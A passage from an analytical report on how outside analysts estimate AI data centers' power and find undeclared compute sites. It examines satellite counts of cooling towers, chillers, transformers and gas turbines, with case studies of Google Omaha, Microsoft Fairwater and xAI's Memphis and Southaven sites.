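A search like this could still be useful. At one minute each, a person could check all 9,900 flagged buildings in 165 hours, or about a month of work, if sharp, recent images were free. At $200 per image, the price the pilot project paid, the images would cost about $2 million. A tip reduces false alarms much more than a better program does. If a newspaper names a county with 1,000 such buildings, the same 1% error rate produces ten false alarms, which an analyst can dismiss in an afternoon. Restricting the search to recently cleared land helps in the same way.

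### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. It is based partly on how cooling equipment changes with data-center size, as the table shows.

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Where else the equipment appears |
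|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Small packaged units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW facility fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like any shop's air conditioning.

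The argument has two weak points. First, there are so many small buildings that 3% of them is still more than 170,000, though Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a 10 MW site has tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small units on an office roof. Second, the type of cooling is a poor guide to size, because Abilene, one of the world's largest AI sites, uses air-cooled chillers. The number of units is probably a better sign. A 300-ton chiller (the ton is the industry's unit of cooling) removes about 1 MW of heat, so a 1 MW site needs one or two, like a hospital, while a 10 MW site needs at least ten.

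The other support is a 2025 experiment in which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to classify images of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are too few to establish the smallest site the program can detect. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range, or somewhat above it if the sample had few sites just over 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report a false-alarm rate, and without one the 100% recall means little, because a program that called every building a data center would also achieve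 it.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number comes from a single analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort, or an intelligence agency's better satellites, might find smaller ones. Parshall later omits this caveat, writing that facilities above about 10 MW are "readily detectable via satellite" and citing only Koopmanschap and Barten.

Working analysts focus on larger sites. FAS confined its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can occupy existing buildings and lack the distinctive equipment. Epoch says it probably misses many sites below 100 MW. These figures are consistent with the 10 MW limit, because recognising a 10 MW site in an image already centred on it is much easier than finding it in a whole province.

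The gap below 10 MW is large enough to matter for an international agreement. Parshall calculates that 2,048 H100 chips, drawing 3.3 MW with their cooling, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two years. That site would be about as large as the biggest one Clymer's program missed. Two of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, so training in one undetected building could violate either. Newer chips make the problem worse. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch estimates for Colossus 2, a site with 10 MW of IT power would hold the equivalent of nearly 12,000 H100s.

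Electricity records could expose smaller sites. Parshall finds that an undisguised group of 16 H100 chips, using about 26 kilowatts around the clock, would stand out on its own meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and reduced hidden cannabis farms' electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used about 20 to 40 kilowatts. But such detection needs trustworthy data from the local grid, which a foreign government watching a rival would not normally have.

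### How much the search has found

Epoch estimates how much it is missing by comparing the computing capacity at its listed sites with its estimate of all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers have sold. The listed sites' share rose from 15% to 46% in the database's first 13 months. Given the wide confidence interval, between a fifth and seven-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity was still at sites missing from the database.

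Much of what Epoch's catalogue is missing may be easy to see in images, because Epoch adds the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Its coverage shows how far one research group has got, and a well-funded search could probably find more. Epoch has not published a test in which analysts searched a region without leads and then counted what they had missed, so nobody can say how much of the 46% images alone would have revealed.

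Sales records can identify owners whose buildings are still unknown. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78%) could be traced to the companies that owned them, when Epoch had located sites holding only 15%. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were about as powerful as H100s, they would fill 100 sites of 10 MW or 1,000 sites of 1 MW. Satellites might find the 10 MW sites but probably not the 1 MW ones.

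## Counting cooling equipment to estimate power

The best visible evidence of a data center's power is its cooling equipment. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units, estimates how much heat each can remove, and converts the total into IT power. Identifying the type is the riskiest step, because a fan six metres wide may remove 2 MW of heat or nearly 9 MW, depending on the equipment underneath it.

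### How the machines work

In an air-cooled chiller, water from the data hall passes its heat to a cold refrigerant, which boils into a gas. A compressor squeezes the gas until it is hotter than the outside air, so that fans can cool it back into a liquid. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a large chiller with 18 fans that removes 2 MW of heat and uses 500 kW of electricity to do so on a 35°C day. Abilene's chillers have 24 fans each. At the same capacity per fan, each would remove about 2.7 MW, and a building there with 103 MW of IT power would need at least 39 chillers.

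A dry cooler has no compressor. Pumps push hot water through a coil and fans blow outside air across it, as in a car's radiator, so the water can't get colder than the air. An air-cooled condenser is the outdoor half of a refrigeration system whose compressor is elsewhere, often indoors. Its coil carries refrigerant instead of water, but an analyst looking down at the fans can't tell which fluid is in the pipes.

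Water-cooled chillers are much larger than air-cooled ones, and a few of them can serve a whole building. Their hot water goes to an evaporative cooling tower outside, which sprays it over a packing material while a fan draws air through the material. Large towers often have several cells, each with its own fan.

| Equipment | View from above | Heat removed by a large unit |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans, on the ground or the roof | 2–3 MW, with 18 or more fans |
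| Dry cooler | Grid of fans over a coil, much like a chiller | Up to 2 MW, with more than 20 fans |
| Air-cooled condenser | Same as a dry cooler | From 100 kW for a small unit to about 2 MW per six-metre fan |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually nothing | 15–20 MW |
| Evaporative cooling tower | Rectangular block with a few very large fans | 7–8 MW per fan |

An analyst who mistakes a dry cooler for an air-cooled chiller will still get roughly the right amount of heat, because both remove about 0.1 MW per small fan. Mistaking either for a cooling tower causes a much larger error, because a tower also removes heat by evaporating water. As a rough calculation, suppose a fan 5.5 m wide moves air at 7 metres per second, or about 200 kg per second. If the air warms by 10°C as it passes over a dry coil, each kilogram carries off about 10 kilojoules, so the fan removes 2 MW. In a tower, each kilogram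 of air might also pick up 15 grams of water vapour. Evaporating that much water takes about 36 kilojoules, so the same fan removes more than 7 MW.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit with a regression, a formula fitted to known data and used to predict new cases. It collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked at how capacity relates to the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, all of which an analyst can measure from above. It uses separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers.

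These features predict capacity because heat removal depends on airflow, which depends on the total area of the fans. Counting fans without measuring them is risky because their sizes vary. AMCA (2025), an association of fan manufacturers, reports that data-center equipment is moving from the standard 0.9 m fan to fans 1.5 m or more in diameter. A 1.5 m fan has 2.8 times the area of a 0.9 m fan, so a formula based on counts of older fans would underestimate the capacity of newer equipment.

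Small fans are also hard to measure. In a 30 cm image, a 1.5 m fan is five pixels wide, so a one-pixel error in diameter changes the estimated area by around 40%. The same error on a 5.5 m tower fan changes the estimate by about 11%. For chillers, the outline of the whole unit is probably a better guide than the width of any one fan.

Epoch converts the capacity into power with two formulas:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

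Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch puts total cooling capacity between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

### Google's towers in Omaha

Epoch's main worked example is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The published caption describes seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5 m fans, and gives a modelled capacity of 210.5 MW. Epoch compares this with a permitted water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute (gpm). By industry convention, a tower needs 3 gpm for each ton of capacity, and a tower ton is 4,396 watts:

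144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permitted flow covers twice as many towers as the caption describes. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers in two buildings, with two cells per tower and 5,160 gpm per cell. A building with seven towers would have half the flow and about 106 MW of cooling.

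The caption very probably pairs one building's towers with two buildings' capacity; otherwise, the model overestimated the building by a factor of two. A capacity of 210.5 MW comes to 15 MW per fan with 14 fans, twice the usual figure for a large cell, but 7.5 MW per fan with 28. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also lists 79 MW of IT power per building, and a building that size would hardly need 210 MW of cooling. The model therefore appears to match the permit closely, but for two buildings together.

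Epoch's methodology gives no standard value for the cooling overhead, but the Omaha figures imply one. The first two buildings have 158 MW of IT power between them, and 210.5 ÷ 158 is 1.33. For a single building, the full calculation is:

7 towers × 15.04 MW = 105.3 MW of cooling

105.3 ÷ 1.33 = 79 MW of IT power

79 × 1.2 = 95 MW of facility power

The towers can remove 10 MW more heat than the facility power, although a building can't give off more heat than the power it uses. One spare tower would explain the difference, since the other six can remove 90 MW. Alternatively, the peak PUE may be higher than 1.2. An ordinary ton of refrigeration is 3,517 watts, and the tower ton is a quarter larger because it allows for the heat of the chillers' compressors. If Omaha's compressors used that much power on a hot day, the towers would remove 84 MW from the rest of the building and 21 MW from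 the compressors, and facility power would be at least 105 MW. Some Google sites have no chillers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, and an outsider can't see whether Omaha has any.

The same source describes another group of Google data centers in which 28 cells cool an IT load of about 200 MW, or 7.1 MW per cell. At that ratio, an Omaha building would have 100 MW of IT power instead of 79 MW. The choice of overhead can change the estimate by about a quarter even when the analyst counts and measures every fan correctly.

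Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and the Council Bluffs (East) entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* both list 237 MW for three buildings, or 79 MW each, the same as at Omaha. Google repeats its designs, so if 79 MW is wrong for one building, it is probably wrong for all nine, and the error won't average out when the sites are added together.

The design may also be changing. At Council Bluffs, the third building's towers are farther apart than those of the first two, and the tower models vary slightly. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's notice *Westwood Solutions LLC* proposed allowing 24 more two-cell towers at Omaha, a number that does not divide evenly into groups of seven. 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha* confirms that Westwood Solutions represents Google there. Google plans to use air cooling at a new site in Wilbarger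 County, Texas, according to ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water*, so counting towers won't help estimate power there.

### Spare units and hot days

Operators install spare chillers so that a breakdown doesn't stop the computers. If a building needs ten chillers and has eleven, an analyst who counts them all will overestimate its power by 10%. If one chiller in every group of four is a spare, the error is 33%. Watching which fans turn wouldn't necessarily reveal the spares. The equipment maker Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* recommends running the redundant chillers along with the others, each at a lower load, to save electricity.

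Trane's design also limits each chiller to 730 tons, although the machine can deliver 850. An analyst who identified the right model and used its maximum capacity from a catalogue would overestimate the cooling by 16%. Including the spare chillers would increase the error.

Capacity also depends on the weather and the water temperature. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the incoming water and the outside air. With 45°C water, a unit that removes 1 MW on a 35°C day would remove about 2 MW on a 25°C day. Cooling towers also depend on humidity, and perform better in dry Arizona than in humid Singapore. The same machine can have different useful capacities at two sites, and operators size their plants for local summers.

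Manufacturers publish capacity ratings for particular conditions, which may differ from those at the site. Based on the specifications, true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what Epoch AI's model predicts, though Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. An analyst can reduce this uncertainty by using local temperature records, but the operator sets the water temperature. Some dry coolers and chillers also have pads that are wetted on hot days to cool the incoming air, which raises capacity without changing the number or size of the fans.

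### Buildings with little to count

Indoor chillers release their heat through outdoor cooling towers, so the analyst should count only the towers. Adding the chillers would count the same heat twice. Colossus has both cooling towers and outdoor air-cooled chillers, which probably serve different loads. If so, the analyst can add their capacities but needs a separate model for each type of equipment.

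A central cooling plant can make it hard to estimate each building's power. At the Google site with 28 cells, pipes connect three data centers to one plant. The equipment count can still be used to estimate the site's total power, but dividing that total among the buildings takes other evidence. A site that releases its heat into water may have no large fans. Google cools one data center in Finland with seawater, and it would be easy to underestimate the power of a similar site.

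Amazon's standard building is a more common problem, and Epoch AI excludes it from the cooling model. SemiAnalysis found no chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers outside at an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, whose largest building has 50 MW of IT power. The firm believes the building draws in outside air through slatted openings in the walls, blows it through the servers and expels it through roof fans.

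Older designs from Microsoft and Meta work in much the same way. A common 48 MW Microsoft design filters outside air, moistens it when the weather is hot, and sends it straight into the server rooms. One such site near Phoenix, Arizona, has no cooling towers, even though temperatures often exceed 30°C, because the dry desert air cools enough when water evaporates into it.

An analyst could try to estimate power from the size of the air openings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 165 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt of heat. At that rate, 50 MW of heat requires about 3,900 cubic metres of air per second, or about 1,600 square metres of openings if the air enters at 2.5 metres per second. The openings face sideways, so measuring them would take an oblique image, and the assumed air speed could easily be wrong by half. With this method, an analyst could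 tell a 50 MW building from a 10 MW one, but probably not from a 70 MW one.

The exception may cover even the largest site on Epoch's list, Amazon's New Carlisle campus. If the campus is made up of such fanless buildings, its 1,037 MW figure must come mainly from filings and other evidence.

### The Fairwater mistake

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than spare units and weather combined. Epoch's researchers made this mistake at Fairwater, Microsoft's AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Its cooling plant has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Fans that size usually sit on evaporative cooling towers, and Fairwater's are slightly wider than the ones at Omaha.

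Epoch's researchers applied the cooling-tower model to the cooling units of the first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. They considered this unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* currently estimates the building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original result.

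The whole error came from assuming that the machines evaporated water. The fan model seems to have worked as intended. Divided among 172 fans, 1.5 GW is 8.7 MW each, which is reasonable for a tower fan a little larger than Omaha's. The current estimate is 2.1 MW per fan, which is reasonable for a fan of that size over a dry coil.

Sources disagree about what the machines are. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls them closed-loop dry coolers, which fits the statement in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) that the liquid circulates continuously with no evaporation. Strictly speaking, a condenser would contain refrigerant. For a rough power estimate, whether the machines evaporate water matters much more than this distinction.

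Other evidence supports the lower figure. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives a capacity of 337.6 MW, while Lockwood identifies Fairwater with a planned 450 MW data center. Neither specifies whether its figure is for IT power or facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch's 369 MW becomes 443 MW of facility power, so Lockwood's figure and Epoch's may be for the same building. Epoch now bases its estimate on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips, and no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for the site.

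The size of the building was a useful check only because Epoch's researchers had a sense of what was normal. CRN puts the floor space at 1.2 million square feet, or 111,000 square metres. Microsoft's racks there draw about 140 kW each, so 1.5 GW would power some 10,700 of them. Each would have more than 10 square metres of floor, so that much equipment could physically fit. As racks become denser, analysts will find it harder to dismiss a large power estimate based on the building's size.

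Water use is a stronger test of whether a site relies on evaporative cooling. Removing 1.5 GW of heat by evaporation takes about 625 litres of water per second, or 54 million litres a day at full load. A supply that large would probably appear in the local utility's plans. Microsoft (2025) told Wisconsin residents that its new buildings would use mostly "zero-water" cooling, which rules out evaporative towers as the main equipment. In a country without such disclosures, an analyst might have to watch for vapour above the fans in cold weather.

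Estimates of Fairwater's power have remained unusually unstable. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), published in November, Epoch AI projected 3.3 GW of facility power from four buildings and warned that these figures were more speculative than its others. By July 2026, Epoch expected 2.26 GW of IT power from eleven buildings. Microsoft had changed the site plan by then, so the misread fans may not account for much of the revision.

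### Warmer water

Liquid cooling is changing the relationship between visible cooling equipment and power. In a traditional air-cooled data center, chillers might cool the water to 7°C, which takes a lot of electricity in most climates. Liquid that cools AI chips directly can be much warmer. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's new Rubin systems could use water at 45°C and would not need chillers.

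The coolant's temperature largely determines what equipment the operator has to install outside. Researchers at NC State who model liquid-cooled data centers match different temperature classes to different equipment, from chillers with cooling towers to dry coolers alone. On a 35°C day, a dry cooler can't cool water that returns from the chips at 30°C, so the site needs chillers or towers. If the water returns at 55°C, the dry cooler can shed heat to air that is 20 degrees cooler.

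A regression based on the size and number of fans can't account for water temperature. Suppose two sites have identical dry coolers and 35°C summers, but water returns from the chips at 45°C at one and 55°C at the other. The second site has twice the temperature difference between water and outside air, so it can support roughly twice the IT power with the same number of fans. A model fitted to catalogue ratings for cooler water would underestimate that site's power. Spare units lead to overestimates, and an analyst has no reason to assume that the two errors cancel out.

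The type of cooling also affects the conversion from IT power to facility power. The 18-fan chiller that removes 2 MW uses 500 kW, so cooling alone adds about 25% to the power of the computers on a hot day. A site that relies on dry coolers needs cooling power only for fans and pumps. If its peak PUE is 1.15, a site with 100 MW of IT power needs 115 MW, whereas Epoch's default for smaller companies would give 140 MW. Analysts can therefore underestimate the IT power of a site with dry coolers and overestimate its overhead.

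Operators may keep their chillers even though the newest chips can do without them. A building may also contain storage and other equipment that needs cold air, and an owner who rents out space may want to accommodate older chips. Trane's reference design for a 1 GW AI site still includes air-cooled chillers. At Fairwater, about a tenth of the capacity is traditional servers cooled with outside air, with water added on the hottest days.

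Knowing the chip generation would help an analyst judge how warm the cooling water could be. But analysts often have to infer the generation, and they then use the estimated power to calculate the number of chips. If they also used the inferred generation to choose a water temperature, a wrong guess would affect both the power estimate and the chip count. A utility record or a disclosed grid connection would keep that error out of the power estimate, since it gives the power without any assumption about the cooling.

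## Reading substations, transformers, turbines and generators

All of a data center's power has to come through a power line and a transformer or from a generator, so the electrical equipment gives analysts a second estimate of power that doesn't depend on the temperature of the cooling water. Each line, transformer and generator sets an upper limit on the power it can supply. A substation built for 150 MW can't supply 200 MW for long, but it may be supplying only 50 MW or none at all.

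### Lines and transformers

High-voltage power travels on sets of three wires, and each set is a circuit. The power a circuit carries is

apparent power = √3 × voltage × current

The current in a power line can't rise very far, because it heats the wires and makes them sag towards the ground. A circuit carrying 1,000 amperes delivers 239 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the unit of apparent power) at 138 kilovolts (kV) and 598 MVA at 345 kV.

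An analyst with a good oblique photograph can often guess a power line's voltage, because higher voltages need longer insulators and wider gaps between wires. The current the line can safely carry is harder to judge, because it depends on the wire, which is only about 3 cm thick and barely visible from orbit. A tower with six wires usually carries two circuits, but if the utility wants to keep supplying the site when one fails, it can count on the capacity of only one.

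The power bottleneck may also be many kilometres from the site. Fortune (2025) reported that when xAI wanted more power for Colossus in January 2025, the head of the Memphis utility called the limit "a physics problem, not a political problem". The utility had to study each request because too much load on the transmission lines could disrupt service elsewhere.

An analyst should first check that the yard where the line ends has transformers. A switchyard routes power without changing its voltage and generally contains none, according to the Federation of American Scientists, though its steel frames look much like a substation's. Multiplying a transformer's MVA rating by the power factor, the share of apparent power that does useful work, gives its capacity in megawatts. A power factor of 0.95 is a reasonable assumption for a data center.

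It is hard to estimate a transformer's rating from its size. In transformers of similar design, the voltage the windings can handle grows with the cross-section of the iron core, and the current grows with the cross-section of the copper. Both areas grow with the square of the transformer's length, so

rating ∝ length² × length² = length⁴

A transformer with twice the rating of another is only about 19% longer. If the true length is 10% more than the analyst measured, the true rating is 46% higher than the estimate. On an 8 m transformer, 10% is less than three pixels in a 30 cm image.

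Transformers follow this rule only loosely because higher voltages require more space for insulation, and the outline seen from above includes radiators and fans. One transformer may also have three ratings, such as 36, 48 and 60 MVA, depending on how many of its fans are running. Comparing the transformer with one of the same design and known rating is safer than using the formula alone.

### A hypothetical substation

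Suppose an image shows four identical transformers beside a data hall, and a comparison with a known model suggests that each can handle 60 MVA. If the operator keeps one as a spare, the estimate is:

3 × 60 MVA × 0.95 = 171 MW of facility power

171 ÷ 1.4 = 122 MW of IT power

But if all four transformers carry load and the owner is a big cloud company with a peak PUE of 1.2, the same picture implies 228 MW of facility power and 190 MW of IT power. Uncertainty about the transformers' size widens the range further. If the analyst knew only their lengths, to within 10%, the first estimate of 171 MW could be anything from 112 to 250 MW.

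The power line's capacity is a check on the transformer estimate. One 138 kV circuit carrying 1,000 amperes can deliver 227 MW (239 MVA at a power factor of 0.95), so if one transformer is a spare, the transformers are the tighter limit. At 69 kV, the circuit could deliver only 114 MW, and the analyst should use that figure instead.

Large sites often lower the voltage in two steps, for example from 345 to 138 kV in one yard and from 138 to 34.5 kV in another. The same power passes through both sets of transformers, so an analyst who adds their ratings will count it twice.

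### The third substation in Memphis

Colossus occupies a former Electrolux factory in a Memphis industrial park. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), labelled two substations on a Google Earth image of the area: an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the building and a future 150 MW one to the northwest. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows a third substation to the southeast. FAS inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as the northwestern one.

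The utility's figures support the inference. MLGW (2025) reported on 5 May that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. Another substation was under construction and would supply a further 150 MW by the end of the year if the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned power company, approved the request.

However, this wasn't a blind test, since MLGW had published the answer five months before the satellite image was taken. The comparison was also unusually easy because xAI had asked for two equal blocks of power at one site and the same utility was connecting both, so similar substations were likely. Elsewhere, two yards of the same size could have very different capacities, because much of the area is empty space that keeps high-voltage parts apart.

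The 142 and 150 MW figures are also amounts of electric service, and the transformers may be able to handle more. The case shows that an analyst can extend one known figure to a neighbouring substation of the same type, but it provides little evidence that a substation's capacity can be estimated from its area alone.

### Backup generators

An operator who wants to keep the whole site running through a blackout needs enough backup generation for its peak load. Data-center diesel generators commonly produce 2 to 3 MW each, so 60 of them would suggest a peak load of 120 to 180 MW. This estimate would be too high if some of the generators were spares.

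Estimates of peak power based on backup generators are more likely to be too low at the biggest sites. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One plausible reason is that a training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, whereas a bank's website has to stay up. Operators who accept occasional interruptions can save money by backing up only the cooling pumps, the network and part of the computing.

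### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Gas turbines are easier to recognise than diesel generators. FAS identifies the turbines at Colossus by their cylindrical exhaust stacks, which look like circles from above, and by the square grey filters that clean the incoming air. The turbines stand in rows, facing the same way.

xAI brought in turbines because its computers were ready before the grid connection was. On 31 March 2025, a photographer on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, took the oblique pictures that showed 35 of them. Local officials maintained that only 15 were running. Thermal images showed nearly all 35 in operation, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). The thermal camera was a handheld one that the photographer used from an airplane, Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* explains.

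Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reported at the time that xAI first applied for a permit in the winter, six months after it began operating as many as 35 turbines, and that none had a permit until July. This contradicts FAS, which writes that permits from 2024 allowed 15 temporary turbines. The number 15 comes from the permit that the Shelby County Health Department issued on 2 July 2025 for permanent turbines with pollution controls.

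xAI presented the first turbines as a stopgap. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), which set out the company's plans in May, stated that the turbines used for the first phase would leave within two months. About half of the operating turbines would stay until the second new substation was ready and then serve as backup. The Health Department concluded that xAI had met all applicable regulations, according to the Tri-State Defender.

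Removing half of the 35 turbines would have left 17 or 18, but thermal images from 1 July showed 24 still on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, which cites SELC. By 19 October FAS could count only 12 in a satellite image, and took this as a sign that xAI was complying with its permit. The count supports compliance with the permit's limit of 15 turbines, but it doesn't show whether the pollution controls, which were the permit's main purpose, worked.

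SELC appealed against the permit on 16 July on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and one other group (NAACP, 2025). *Primary documents*, an unsigned online chronology, records that the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December by six votes to one.

### Adding up the Southaven plant

xAI built a much larger gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, which is just across the state line in Memphis. Outsiders' counts there can be checked against the company's own records. In September 2025 xAI's consultant told the state regulator that the plant would have 18 turbines, and aerial photographs from 31 October show 18. In December the consultant announced nine more. Photographs from 3 January 2026 show at least 27.

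Both sets of evidence appear in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began a federal lawsuit against xAI on 14 April. The plaintiffs' side had the consultant's emails as well as the photographs, so it too may have known what the emails said before it counted the turbines, but anyone can recount them in the published pictures.

Converting the turbine count into megawatts requires knowing each turbine's model. The complaint distinguishes the two main models by their exhaust stacks, which are round on the SMT-130 and rectangular on the larger TM2500. It then multiplies the number of each model by its capacity. The table compares the result with a calculation that uses higher capacity ratings.

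| Model | Number | Rating in the complaint | Total | Higher rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 | 14 | 13 MW | 182 MW | 16.5 MW | 231 MW |
| TM2500, generation 6 | 4 | 22 MW | 88 MW | 25 MW | 100 MW |
| TM2500, generations 7 and 8 | 8 | 25 MW | 200 MW | 25 MW | 200 MW |
| M35 | 1 | 25 MW | 25 MW | 35 MW | 35 MW |
| All turbines | 27 | | 495 MW | | 566 MW |

The higher ratings match the consultant's total of 400.5 MW for the first 18 turbines (seven SMT-130s, ten TM2500s and the M35): (7 × 16.5) + (10 × 25) + 35 = 400.5. The complaint gives 495 MW as a minimum. The two totals for the whole plant differ by 14%, even though both assume the same machines. The cooling method usually leaves much more uncertainty than that. Actual output would be lower on hot days, because warm air is thinner and a turbine takes in less of it.

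An analyst who counts turbines without identifying them can make a larger error. Taft (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* that xAI had added 19 more by early May 2026, and that a spreadsheet of their apparent capacities suggested an increase of more than 500 MW. The first 27 averaged about 18 MW each by the complaint's figures. An analyst who applied that average to the 19 new turbines would estimate only 348 MW, at least 30% below the spreadsheet's figure.

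Counts also go out of date quickly. The complaint's last satellite image, from 7 April, shows at least 27 turbines. xAI had added six more by the time the NAACP filed the complaint a week later, according to a later motion described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*. *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs counted at least 57 in June. News From The States later put the number at 69.

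### The lawsuit over the turbines

The plaintiffs argue that xAI needed a Clean Air Act permit before it installed any of these machines. Mississippi's regulator had told the company it didn't need one, because the turbines were on trailers and would be there only temporarily. The Environmental Protection Agency issued new turbine standards in January 2026, but a senior Mississippi official told the Memphis Flyer that he had seen nothing in them that outright required a permit.

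xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that states have the main responsibility for applying federal air standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department supported the company in June. A statement in support of xAI warned that holding back its Grok models would impair the military's ability to carry out its mission.

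On 20 October the judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to stop the suit, and on 30 October the judge rejected xAI's motion to dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge held in the second ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The judge did not decide in that ruling whether xAI had broken the law.

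xAI has a permit for a permanent plant at Southaven with 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1,200 MW. It agreed with the regulator to start removing the temporary turbines as early as August 2026 and finish by July 2027, according to the investor news service Webull. During the changeover, old and new turbines may stand side by side, and an analyst who counts both would overestimate the power available to the data centers.

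### When the equipment misleads

Colossus 2 also shows how nearby equipment can mislead an analyst about where a data center gets its power. A very large substation stands just west of the building, and a TVA gas plant operates just across the state line. But MLGW (2025) stated on 22 July 2025 that it was providing about 0.5 MW to the address and was not powering the supercomputer. The power was to come from xAI's own plant, which is in another state and would not appear in an image cropped to the data center.

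The first Colossus site shares its industrial park with a steel mill, a wastewater plant and a TVA gas plant, so an analyst who attributed every nearby substation to xAI could greatly overestimate the site's power supply. Tracing the overhead wires can help. Where the cables run underground, images taken during construction may show the open trench.

New equipment may also be idle. In May 2025 xAI's second new substation was under construction, although TVA had not yet approved the extra 150 MW. Utilities often install large transformers early because replacing them later is expensive. A new campus may therefore have a substation sized for buildings that don't exist yet, in which case the substation is a better guide to the owner's plans than to the current load. Counting the finished halls and their cooling equipment gives a lower estimate that is probably closer to present capacity.

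An indoor substation's roof hides most of the evidence of its capacity. The building's footprint is a poor guide because some indoor substations use gas insulation, which allows high-voltage parts to stand much closer together than they can in open air. Images taken before the roof went on might show the number of transformer bays. Otherwise, the lines leading into the building may be the only visible limit on how much power it can handle.

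A site's power total should include only sources that run at the same time for long periods. Batteries have a power rating but generate no electricity. In May 2025, Colossus had 150 MW of batteries and a 150 MW grid supply, which did not amount to 300 MW of sustained supply. The batteries were there to carry the site through outages and periods of peak grid demand, when xAI had agreed to draw less from the grid. The 15 permanent turbines have a similar role, since the Greater Memphis Chamber describes them as secondary emergency backup.

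### Permits and grid filings

Written records can settle many of these questions. An air permit for diesel generators usually gives their number and individual capacity, so the analyst doesn't have to guess whether a container holds a 2 MW or a 3 MW machine. A permit for gas turbines can show the size of a plant before construction starts. According to the NAACP, the draft permit for the permanent Southaven plant listed 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 MW. That is an average of about 29 MW per turbine.

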